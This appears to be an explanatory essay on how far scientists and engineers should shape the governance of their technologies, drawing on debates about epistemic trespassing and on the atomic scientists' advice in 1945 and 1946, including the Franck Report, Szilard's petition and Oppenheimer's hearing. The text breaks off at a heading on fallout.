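# Should technologists help govern what they build? The case for taking part and the limits of technical expertise

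## The argument about technologists and public decisions

Technologists, meaning the scientists, engineers and company leaders who build a technology or do the research behind it, often know before anyone else what it can do. People have argued at least since the atomic bomb about how large a part technologists should play in the social governance of technology, which is the laws, rules, institutions and public decisions that societies use to control it. One side holds that early knowledge brings a duty to help shape policy. The other side answers that technical skill doesn't give anyone special skill in judging how a technology will affect people, or the right to decide for them.

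A city council deciding whether to install face-recognition cameras in the main railway station might ask the engineer who wrote the software for advice. The software compares every passer-by with a police list of wanted people and sends an alert when it finds a match. Suppose tests show that it wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand and recognises nine wanted people out of ten. If 100,000 people pass through in a day and ten of them are on the list, the police receive about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, so roughly eleven alerts in every twelve point to an innocent person. A councillor who has heard only that the system is "99.9% accurate" will not expect that. The engineer is the right person to explain it, because whether a technology works, how it fails and whether anyone can make it secure are technical questions.

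The council also wants to know what will happen next. Officers might stop all 109 people, stop only those who look suspicious to them, or lose patience and ignore the alerts. Wanted people might start taking the bus. A later council might add people with unpaid fines to the list. These are social forecasts, predictions of what people, markets or institutions will do once a technology is in use, and years of working on the code help only a little in making them. Somebody also has to decide whether nine arrests justify a hundred wrongful stops, and whether it matters if the stops fall mainly on one neighbourhood. Those are value questions, about which outcomes are acceptable, for whom, and in exchange for what, and no test of the software could answer them.

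Anyone who "judges a technology" tends to do all of this at once, and an expert can sound equally expert throughout. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of a scientist who may know a great deal about how viruses evolve and still be badly placed to weigh a lockdown's benefits against its drawbacks. Ben Green (2018) gives a software example in *Data Science as Political Action*. A tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend could meet every standard of accuracy and fairness, and courts that used it could still do harm, because it would make unjust practices look respectable and deeper reform harder.

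What an artefact does and what people do with it differ most for a dual-use technology, which can serve beneficial and harmful purposes, or civilian and military ones. In *The Value Of Science*, an address to the US National Academy of Sciences, the physicist Richard Feynman (1955) illustrated this with a proverb he had heard in a Buddhist temple in Honolulu: everyone holds the key to the gates of heaven, and the same key opens the gates of hell. Feynman said that scientific knowledge gives people power but no instructions for using it.

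### Four answers

Feynman's own answer was to keep out. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his reminiscences of the wartime bomb laboratory, he described Sunday walks in the canyons with the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher. Von Neumann gave him the idea "that you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in", from which Feynman said, half-jokingly, that he developed a very powerful sense of social irresponsibility. In a fuller version, which Futility Closet (2014) reprints from Christopher Sykes's book *No Ordinary Genius* (1994), he added that, from what he later read, von Neumann seemed to have felt responsible all the time.

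Two of Feynman's friends gave more sober reasons in the same book. Bethe had spent years after 1945 trying to get governments to act sensibly on atomic weapons, but he thought Feynman was quite right to stay away. He believed that only a small fraction of scientists should take on public duties, and that some of the best should do nothing but science. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said that questions of good and bad belong to people who understand human relations and the causes of suffering better than he did. The worst thing he could imagine was somebody asking him to decide whether an innovation was good. Bethe's argument is about the division of labour, so a scientist who accepts it must still decide whether to take on public duties. Minsky's argument is about competence and applies to any technologist who knows as little about people as he thought he did.

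*Advocacy* draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, one of whom complained about colleagues who move between fields without saying where their expertise stops, and who then lose credibility in their own field.

Don Prosnitz (2007), in *Whose Responsibility?*, called the arguments against scientists joining policy debates persuasive but rejected part of what they seem to imply. He thought scientists should learn the techniques for forecasting and evaluating the social impact of technology but leave the value questions alone. He wanted the planners of major research initiatives to include impact studies and formal requirements to mitigate known harms, and he wanted scientists to reduce the harms of their own work without waiting for orders.

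A second, more common answer is that technologists should inform public decisions and let others make them. Its best-known version is in *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Pielke contrasts an issue advocate, who uses expertise to steer a decision towards one option, with an honest broker, who sets out the range of options so that decision-makers can choose by their own values. He gives the example of a tornado heading for a building. Everybody inside wants to live, so a forecast of the tornado's path practically settles what to do. In a dispute over abortion, the parties want different things, and no amount of data will bring them together. Experts who treat a dispute over values as if data could settle it present a preference as a finding, which Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy. He also doubts that one person can usually be an honest broker, and prefers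 committees whose members disagree. *On Being a Scientist*, from the US National Academies, similarly advises researchers whose discoveries affect public affairs to draw attention to the issues, perhaps by setting up a forum of experts with different perspectives.

Despite his irresponsibility, Feynman once informed officials very well. Staff at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, were handling the material dangerously. The army had not realised that water slows neutrons, so that a small fraction of the uranium needed for a bomb can start a lethal reaction in solution. It also told the staff as little as possible. Feynman told the officers that nobody could follow safety rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless he could explain the physics to the staff. A colonel thought for five minutes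 and agreed. Feynman had explained the danger of secrecy, but the decision was made by the colonel, who knew the reasons for it.

But officials do not always listen, and some scientists think that informing them is not enough. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science launched a climate website in 2014, it said that it was not scientists' role to tell people what they should do. The philosopher Don Howard (2014), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Has a Duty to Advocate and Act*, called this an evasion of responsibility and contrasted it with the report that James Franck and other scientists on the bomb project wrote in 1945. The chemist F. Sherwood Rowland, who helped discover that the gases then common in spray cans destroy ozone, had made a similar complaint. Naomi Oreskes quotes him in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* as asking what use a predictive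 science was if its practitioners would only stand around until the predictions came true.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took the duty further. During the Second World War he had written a report on predicting the paths of moving targets. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy to use in work on guided missiles, Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that supplying information is not an innocent act when you can see how the recipient will use it. He thought the atomic bomb had shown that scientists were giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it, and he said he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of militarists. He also wrote that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. This social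 forecast was too strong, since armies and navies later also used guided missiles to shoot down attacking aircraft.

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway made the case to his whole profession in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He argued that cryptography rearranges power because it affects who can find out what about whom, so the people who design it are doing something political even when they think of it as mathematics. Writing two years after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of electronic surveillance by the United States and its allies, he urged his colleagues to build tools that would make mass surveillance harder.

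The usual defence against such demands is "I'm just an engineer", meaning that engineers make the tool and other people decide how to use it. Green quotes a computer scientist who answered criticism of his face-recognition software by saying "Anything can be used for good. Anything can be used for bad." Green thinks this point does not justify the defence. He argues that people who write the software that helps decide who gets a job offer, what news people see and where the police patrol already affect who gets what in society. They are therefore political actors whether or not they take a stand, and refusing to take one helps to keep existing arrangements in place. Green does not say that data scientists know the right political answers, which he thinks people can reach only through deliberation and debate. His argument shows that engineers have a responsibility, but not whether their opinions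 about policing are better than anyone else's.

The fourth answer is for builders to set limits on use, either through the terms on which they share or sell the technology or through rules they agree on together. Wiener's refusal was an individual example. Biologists who worked on gene splicing adopted rules collectively in the 1970s, and AI companies forbid certain uses in their terms of service. Builders can act before any law exists, and they control access to the technology. But they may lack legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, which is different from the competence to make it well. The engineer at the city council could answer every question correctly and still have no more right than any other resident to decide about the cameras. A firm that turns down a customer binds only itself, but its refusal starts to resemble governing when there are few other suppliers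 or when the customer is an elected government.

### The non-transfer argument

Minsky's reason for keeping quiet can be set out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

1. Judging the social effects of a technology takes the evidence and skills of other fields, such as economics, law and sociology.
2. The people who build a technology usually lack that evidence and those skills.
3. So their judgement of its social effects carries no special authority.

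Feynman asserted the conclusion in his 1955 address, saying that a scientist looking at non-scientific problems is "just as dumb as the next guy". He offered the address itself as proof, because its topic, the value of science, is not a scientific subject. In 1945, the panel of four physicists that advised the US government on the atomic bomb had similarly said it had no special competence on political questions.

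The conclusion concerns how much weight technologists' views deserve. Many people go straight on from it to "so technologists should keep out", and that step needs a further premise:

4. People whose judgement on a question carries no special authority should keep out of it.

Stated openly, this premise is hard to accept, because it would silence nearly every voter and most legislators. It would also silence the economist, who cannot say how the software fails. A weaker and more plausible premise is that nobody's opinion should get extra weight on one question because of their expertise in another. Under that rule, the engineer speaks to the council as an expert about error rates and as a resident about wrongful stops.

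The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives the fullest defence of the first two premises in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. In his view, experts trespass when they pass judgement in a field where they lack either the evidence or the skill. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but clinical studies did not support this use.

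The harder cases are what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. To explain the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question about the station cameras is also hybridized, as are most questions about the social effects of a technology. A criminologist who gives a verdict on the cameras without learning how often they fail is therefore trespassing too.

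Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing. The other field may have nothing relevant to offer, the trespasser's own evidence may settle the matter, or the trespasser's skills may carry over. He thinks the last is among the most common, and it is the natural one for a technologist used to reasoning about complicated systems. To assess it, he draws on psychology. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. The two tasks were very similar, and skills carry over less well when the tasks differ more. Professional historians with no training in American history read conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high-school pupils did, but less well than specialists in American history. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that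 a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of them answered with a number.

Ballantyne concludes that people should doubt that their skills carry over to a new field unless they have a record of good judgement there. The experiments support this only loosely, since most of them tested pupils on puzzles and the results may not apply to senior engineers. A track record is better evidence, and some of that evidence exists for technologists, such as their forecasts of which jobs machines would take over.

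He suspects that most important questions require experts to trespass on other fields, and he advises them to learn the other field, lower their confidence, or test their answer on a colleague from that field. He also allows experts to make conditional claims without leaving their own field. The engineer can say that if officers stop everyone the system flags, they will stop about a hundred innocent people a day, and let people who know police officers judge whether officers would do that.

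The economist Noah Smith objected in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, that it is often unclear who owns a field. Clergy and sociologists study religion too, for example, so it is unclear why questions about it should belong to philosophers. The objection is strongest for a new technology, because no one has had time to become an expert on its social effects, and "leave it to the other field" is poor advice when that field has produced little relevant work. *Friend or Foe?* (2024), a paper in the journal *Social Epistemology*, defends trespassers more positively by crediting some significant discoveries to outsiders. But the history of science mostly records the outsiders who were right, so these cases are weak evidence of how well outsiders usually do.

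Joshua DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. In Ballantyne's account, the wrong lies in the trespasser's own reasoning, since anyone who notices the missing evidence has grounds for less confidence. DiPaolo wants an explanation that also covers trespassers who never notice, and one in which it matters that they are experts. This affects how to read Feynman's remark, because even if the inventor of the cameras is no more wrong about policing than the next guy, the council may act on the inventor's mistake, while the next guy's has very little effect.

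Modesty may therefore not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, a paper about trials, argues that a witness who merely adds "I am not speaking as an expert" is still trespassing. A judge can keep such a witness off the stand, but a parliamentary committee that has invited an inventor because of the invention will probably listen to whatever else the inventor says.

### When officials defer

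Technologists don't have to seize this authority, because officials may offer it to them. Matthew Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, gave the name "technical deference" to the habit of letting technologists lead on policy questions that go beyond the technology itself. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist and research fellow at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives on the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, and four members with other backgrounds.

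Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that the US government set up under a 2020 law to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared stock of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. The plan responded to an economic worry that high costs and scarce computing might keep everyone outside the big companies from contributing to AI. Congress nevertheless required the task force's twelve members to be technical experts in AI or related fields, though the Biden administration later added an economist and a policy specialist to help them. Their 104-page final report detailed how to run the resource but included only two paragraphs on the nature of the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt adds that, according to market research, the cost of computing is usually not a substantial barrier to newcomers, so the task force may have designed a remedy for a problem it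 had not checked.

Congress asked engineers an economic question, and they answered with a product design. The page count is good evidence of what the members paid attention to, but much weaker evidence that the design was a mistake, and Mittelsteadt supports his claim about barriers with only a passing reference. He says the resource could still be a good idea and that the task force did not fail. He also understands why officials defer. The government's botched launch of Healthcare.gov, its health-insurance website, in 2013 showed how badly it needed people who understood software. He objects when the government hires such people for the top posts and hires few others.

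In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman (2026) questions whether knowing how to code or holding a computer science degree entitles a person to priority in making AI policy. He says that the answer depends on context, but that people can be experts in an artefact without having the tools to make good policy about it. He writes that all we know for certain about the experts in the room is that they won the struggle to be there. He wants officials to hear from many more kinds of people. The political scientist Priscilla Regan found at least seven groups with some claim to expertise on privacy in mobile apps, and Waldman would add people with lay expertise, the reliable knowledge that people without formal credentials gain by living or working with the thing in question.

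Waldman is not a relativist about this. Setting the danger zone for a bomb test still takes nuclear physics, and he thinks not just anyone should do it. But seven or eight groups around a table will disagree, and he leaves it to politics to sort good claims from bad ones. No group's knowledge entitles it to do that sorting.

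## The atomic scientists in 1945 and 1946

In June 1945 two groups of scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, advised the US government on how to use it. They wrote five days apart, before the first bomb test, and gave opposite advice. Both groups said they had no special authority on such questions.

The earlier advice came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which the physicist Arthur Compton directed. Its staff had finished most of their share of the work, and some had begun to think about what nuclear weapons would mean after the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was in charge of policy and chaired an Interim Committee of officials and science administrators. On 1 June the committee concluded that the army should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told his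 staff the next day, setting off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Seven of the scientists, led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, finished a report on 11 June.

### The Franck Report

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) opened *The Franck Report* by saying that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They still felt obliged to offer suggestions, because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. Experts can usually give the public the facts and leave it to weigh them, but in June 1945 the public was not allowed to have them, so the scientists' claim to be heard rested on their access to secret information as much as on their skill.

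Much of the report explains why the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Physicists everywhere knew the basic facts of nuclear power, and Soviet scientists had understood their implications by 1940, so secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. The United States could not monopolise uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had large reserves somewhere. Scientists could also promise no effective defence against the weapon. These were technical judgements, and the Chicago scientists were as well placed as anyone to make them.

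They still made mistakes. They thought that in ten years a bomb might match 20,000 tons of TNT, but the one their colleagues tested in New Mexico five weeks later was already about that powerful. When they worked out whether the country could scatter its cities and factories widely enough to survive an attack, they gave its area as six million square miles, twice the true figure. An edited text, *The "Franck Report"*, gives the area as three million.

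Franck and his colleagues based their case against a surprise attack on forecasts of how people and governments would react. They expected an attack to deeply shock the Soviet Union and even friendly countries, and thought that nobody would then trust the Americans when they proposed to abolish the weapon. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, because ordinary bombing was already reducing its largest cities to ashes. They thought that Americans might recoil too, citing polls in which the public opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war. Without an effective agreement, they wrote, an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They could not settle any of this with physics, and apart from the polls they offered little evidence.

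The Franck Report treated the question of values more carefully than its forecasts. It worked out what should follow if the government considered a ban on nuclear war more important than a quick victory and believed a ban possible, without asserting that the ban was more important. In that case the first explosion should take place in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, so that America could say it had such a weapon and had not used it. If a ban was impossible, the government should put off even a demonstration, because other countries would enter the race later and more reluctantly if they did not know that the bomb worked. On either assumption a surprise attack on Japan was a mistake. As Ballantyne would later point out, experts can make conditional claims like these without claiming authority over the conditions.

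The Franck Report argued conditionally until the end, where it urged the government to treat the bomb as a problem of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". That is a value judgement, since it puts future safety ahead of the lives that the army hoped to save that summer. The report still allowed for using the bomb against Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

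### The Scientific Panel's note

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June and tried to see Stimson. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Compton attached a covering note criticising the report for leaving out the lives that the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

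The museum's historians are unsure whether Stimson saw the report. But von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, write that he responded by asking for the collective view of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb.

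The panel set out its reply in a two-page report dated 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel wanted the use of the bomb to improve international relations, and it recognised an obligation to the nation to use the bomb to help save American lives. It gave no argument for this obligation, which is a value judgement. It recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. It reported that some of its colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration and others wanted immediate military use. The panel sided with the second group because it could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

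The first half of that sentence is mostly a social forecast, though it sounds like a technical finding. Physicists could say how bright the flash would be and how far the blast would reach, but whether the sight would persuade Japan's government to surrender depended on the thinking and disagreements of people whom the four men had never studied. The second half depends on what counts as "acceptable", and so on how to weigh the deaths of Japanese civilians against those of American soldiers. In the next paragraph, the four wrote that they had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that the bomb presented.

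The panel had also answered a different question from the one Franck's committee had raised. The committee wanted a demonstration for the allies, to prepare the way for arms control, whereas the panel, as von Hippel and Yoshida point out, considered a demonstration for the Japanese, to end the war. The panel's four members noted that advocates of a demonstration wished to outlaw atomic weapons, but they judged the proposal by whether it would make Japan surrender.

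Von Hippel and Yoshida show how far physics could have helped answer even this narrower question. Tokyo Bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a bomb could have exploded over the middle without damaging the land. But the light would have peaked after about a second and a half and fallen to a tenth of its peak by eight seconds, so few officials would have seen the explosion, and it would have left no lasting trace. An explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been visible from the city and would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this could possibly have had as much effect on Tokyo as the destruction of two distant cities did.

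The panel may have had doubts that it left out of its note. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow, a friend of Lawrence, recorded Lawrence telling him that he had favoured a demonstration and that the panel's four members had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence wrote back eight days later, after Japan had surrendered, that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. Even an hour's debate does not suggest a long study of the Japanese government.

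On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel. Its members had reached the same conclusion three weeks earlier, so the four physicists were answering an objection to a decision that was already well advanced. Stimson later wrote that he had reached his view independently and that he was responsible for the recommendation to Truman. The committee's dissenter was Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy, who objected to using the bomb without warning. He left his post on 1 July and told Truman in person that the naval blockade had made an all-out invasion unnecessary.

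### A poll and a petition

Compton knew that the Chicago staff disagreed, and in July he suggested a poll. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he covered.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
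| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

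Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project added the top two rows and later wrote that 61% of respondents favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* in 1960 added the second and third rows and found that 72% had wanted a demonstration and a new chance to surrender before the bomb's full use. Both sums are correct, and both include the 69 people in the second row. The ballot did not define "military demonstration in Japan". Some of the 69 may have pictured an attack on an isolated base, and others an attack on a city with a pause afterwards, which is close to what happened.

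Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, went further. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic power. In a covering letter of 4 July to colleagues at other sites, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), he wrote that his petition to the president rested on "purely moral considerations". He left out arguments of expediency because a short petition could not supply the thorough analysis of the postwar situation they required. He also reminded his colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi acts, and said the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

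His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) accepted that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare" but asked Truman not to use them unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed this version. Unlike the panel, Szilard separated the question of whether the bomb would work from whether using it would be right. His signatories had no more moral authority than other citizens, but other citizens could not sign because the bomb was secret.

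Howard Gest, a microbiologist who had worked at Oak Ridge during the war and signed there, later traced the papers in the National Archives. In his paper *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted at least 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, on a separate text that asked for a demonstration, and about 152 across all versions. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Szilard wanted it to go straight to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton. Compton passed it to Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the army dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima. Truman was still abroad, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file.

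In 1946 a War Department captain, Gordon Arneson, wrote that the scientists' views had not been passed on because the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. The department thus used the advice of four men who claimed no special competence in politics as a reason for not passing on the views of about 150 others. Compton had directed the Chicago laboratory, sat on the panel, criticised the Franck Report in its covering note and received the petition. Nearly everything the Chicago scientists sent to Washington therefore went through one person who disagreed with many of them.

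Truman told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration of the bomb and decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw the petition. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that by 1945 the petition could not have stopped the project's momentum anyway, and Gest agrees. Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two army lists that sort its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

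### Civilian control and international control

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they had more success. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had drafted. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many of the project's younger scientists saw it as a way to keep the army in charge and extend wartime secrecy into peacetime research. They formed associations at the project's sites, joined them into what became the Federation of American Scientists, and went to Washington to brief senators and reporters.

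Their seniors were less hostile to the bill, and Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi publicly supported it. In *An Open Letter to the President and the Congress* (1945), scientists and scholars in Pasadena, writing "as private citizens", said that the bill might need substantial changes but that this should not delay action. They also argued that scientists must sit on the new commission, because only a commission with enough of them could fairly judge how far to restrict research. This argument is reasonable on technical grounds, but it would also give scientists a share of the power.

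Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for full civilian control. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the request as part of the Chicago scientists' campaign for McMahon's bill. The army agreed but demanded cuts, some of which had no technical purpose. The censors removed a passage on how surprise use of the bomb could destroy the chance of an international agreement. They also blotted out a sentence, which Wellerstein deciphered in 2014, expressing the fear that other nations would come to see America as "a nascent Germany". The censored version appeared in May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Chicago scientists had founded the previous year.

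Truman signed McMahon's much-amended bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over the laboratories and bomb plants from the army. Officers kept a voice through a liaison committee, and the secrecy rules remained strict. *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that 109 scholars at a Harvard conference in October still unanimously opposed a military monopoly of the atom. The federation's secretary complained there that Truman had not found a leading scientist to chair the commission. Truman chose David Lilienthal, an administrator, as chairman, and Robert Bacher was the only physicist among the other four commissioners.

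Historians usually credit the scientists with helping to stop the May–Johnson bill and give them some credit for the law that replaced it. They had advantages that Franck and Szilard lacked. The public knew that the bomb existed, and senators could question the scientists directly instead of hearing from them through Compton and Groves. The scientists also had expertise on part of the dispute, since they knew from experience how secrecy affects research. Congress decided the value question of whether civilians or generals should control the weapon.

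The campaign for international control failed. The Franck Report had suggested two methods: rationing uranium ore so that no country could make bombs, or accounting for every pound mined. It presented these as preliminary ideas for statesmen and lawyers to study, and said they would work only if countries trusted one another and gave up some sovereignty. Oppenheimer helped draft a bolder plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, under which an international authority would run the mines and the dangerous plants. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet delegates wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the talks were deadlocked. The physicists had worked out how to monitor uranium, but the American and Soviet governments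 could not agree on who should disarm first or who should punish violators.

### How the arms race forecast turned out

Franck's committee had estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, as the scientists had predicted and sooner than the army had hoped. Wellerstein explains that Groves had secretly tried to buy up the world's thorium, which reactors can turn into bomb material, and thought that controlling such ores was the key to keeping the bomb American. The committee had warned that this could not work.

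Their forecasts grew less accurate as they moved away from physics. They expected rivals to catch up with the United States in eight or ten years, but in 1955 the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller than the American one. They thought an arms race was likely to lead to war because an outgunned enemy would be tempted to strike first. They also thought that, without an agreement, the only effective protection was to scatter the population and industry. The United States never scattered its cities, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers still argue about how much the absence of nuclear war is due to fear of retaliation, a taboo against the weapon, or luck.

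The Franck Report correctly predicted an arms race, but that does not show that a demonstration would have prevented one. Its advice to postpone any explosion assumed that other countries would be unsure whether the bomb worked. But in June 1945, the month of the report, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have stopped Stalin. They also doubt that the taboo against using nuclear weapons would have become as strong if nobody had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Compton made a similar point in his covering note to the report.

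The committee's doubts about Japan are harder to test. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had invaded Japanese-held Manchuria in between, and many historians think the invasion mattered more. Japanese army leaders at first played down the bomb, and reportedly told the cabinet that the Hiroshima explosion could have been a conventional one. If these accounts are right, the panel was right that a harmless flash would probably not have ended the war, but its confidence in direct military use looks less well founded.

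### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer went on advising the government as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the scientific panel that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee's members recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. Lawrence, Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, lobbied for it, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Oppenheimer later annoyed the air force by favouring smaller weapons and better air defence, and he argued in public for telling Americans more about the arms race.

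By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the commission, and he told President Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. In November a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information in December, and a three-man board under Gordon Gray heard the case in April and May 1954. All three found that he was loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance, with the board's only scientist voting to restore it. On 29 June the commissioners also refused to restore it, though the only scientist among them voted in favour.

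The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied Oppenheimer clearance because of "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and his friendships with communists, and said that it had attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. The legal basis was the Act that the scientists had campaigned for, which required the commissioners to judge the character, associations and loyalty of people who worked for them. Some of the evidence was serious. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had told an army security officer a "tissue of lies" about a Soviet attempt to get information from him. The commissioners also faulted him for telling the board that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous" about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He had received a letter beforehand in which Glenn Seaborg, an absent member who had also signed the Franck Report, said he could not conclude that the country should hold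 back. In 1945 the Scientific Panel had at least reported its colleagues' disagreement.

But policy took up most of the hearing. The 1954 essay *The Oppenheimer Case* puts the dispute over the hydrogen bomb at some two-thirds of the transcript. The Gray board's majority worried that Oppenheimer "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" to press convictions that were not technical, as Time's *The Atom* reported. In a longer statement excerpted in Time, the board said that officials who cannot judge technical matters must rely on specialists, which gives specialists an "exponential amplification of influence" compared with ordinary citizens. The board described a real danger fairly, and DiPaolo makes a similar complaint about experts who abuse their authority. The board's remedy was much less fair. It wanted officials to make sure that specialists advising outside their field genuinely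 believed the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. A government that applied this test would hear only from advisers who had already accepted its policy.

Thomas Murray, a commissioner who voted against Oppenheimer because of his associations, had a better view of the scientific adviser's role. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, thought that Oppenheimer's technical and political judgements about the hydrogen bomb had proved wrong, but that advisers should not be punished for errors of judgement. He wrote that Oppenheimer's moral opinions carried "no special authority", but that Oppenheimer was "quite right" to voice them because a scientist "is a man before he is a technician".

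Nobody can say how Oppenheimer would have fared if he had supported the hydrogen bomb, because the same hearing covered both the policy dispute and the security charges. Teller and Lawrence went just as far beyond physics when they lobbied for the bomb, and neither lost his clearance. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against him on the ground that the commission had broken its own rules.

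## Physicists' advice on fallout: a fishing boat in 1954 and sheep farms after Chernobyl

Physicists can misjudge governments, but they can also give wrong answers to questions that seem to be purely about physics, such as how far fallout from a bomb will drift or how long a sheep will stay radioactive. The answers depend partly on winds, soils and animals, which other people may know more about.

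### The Lucky Dragon

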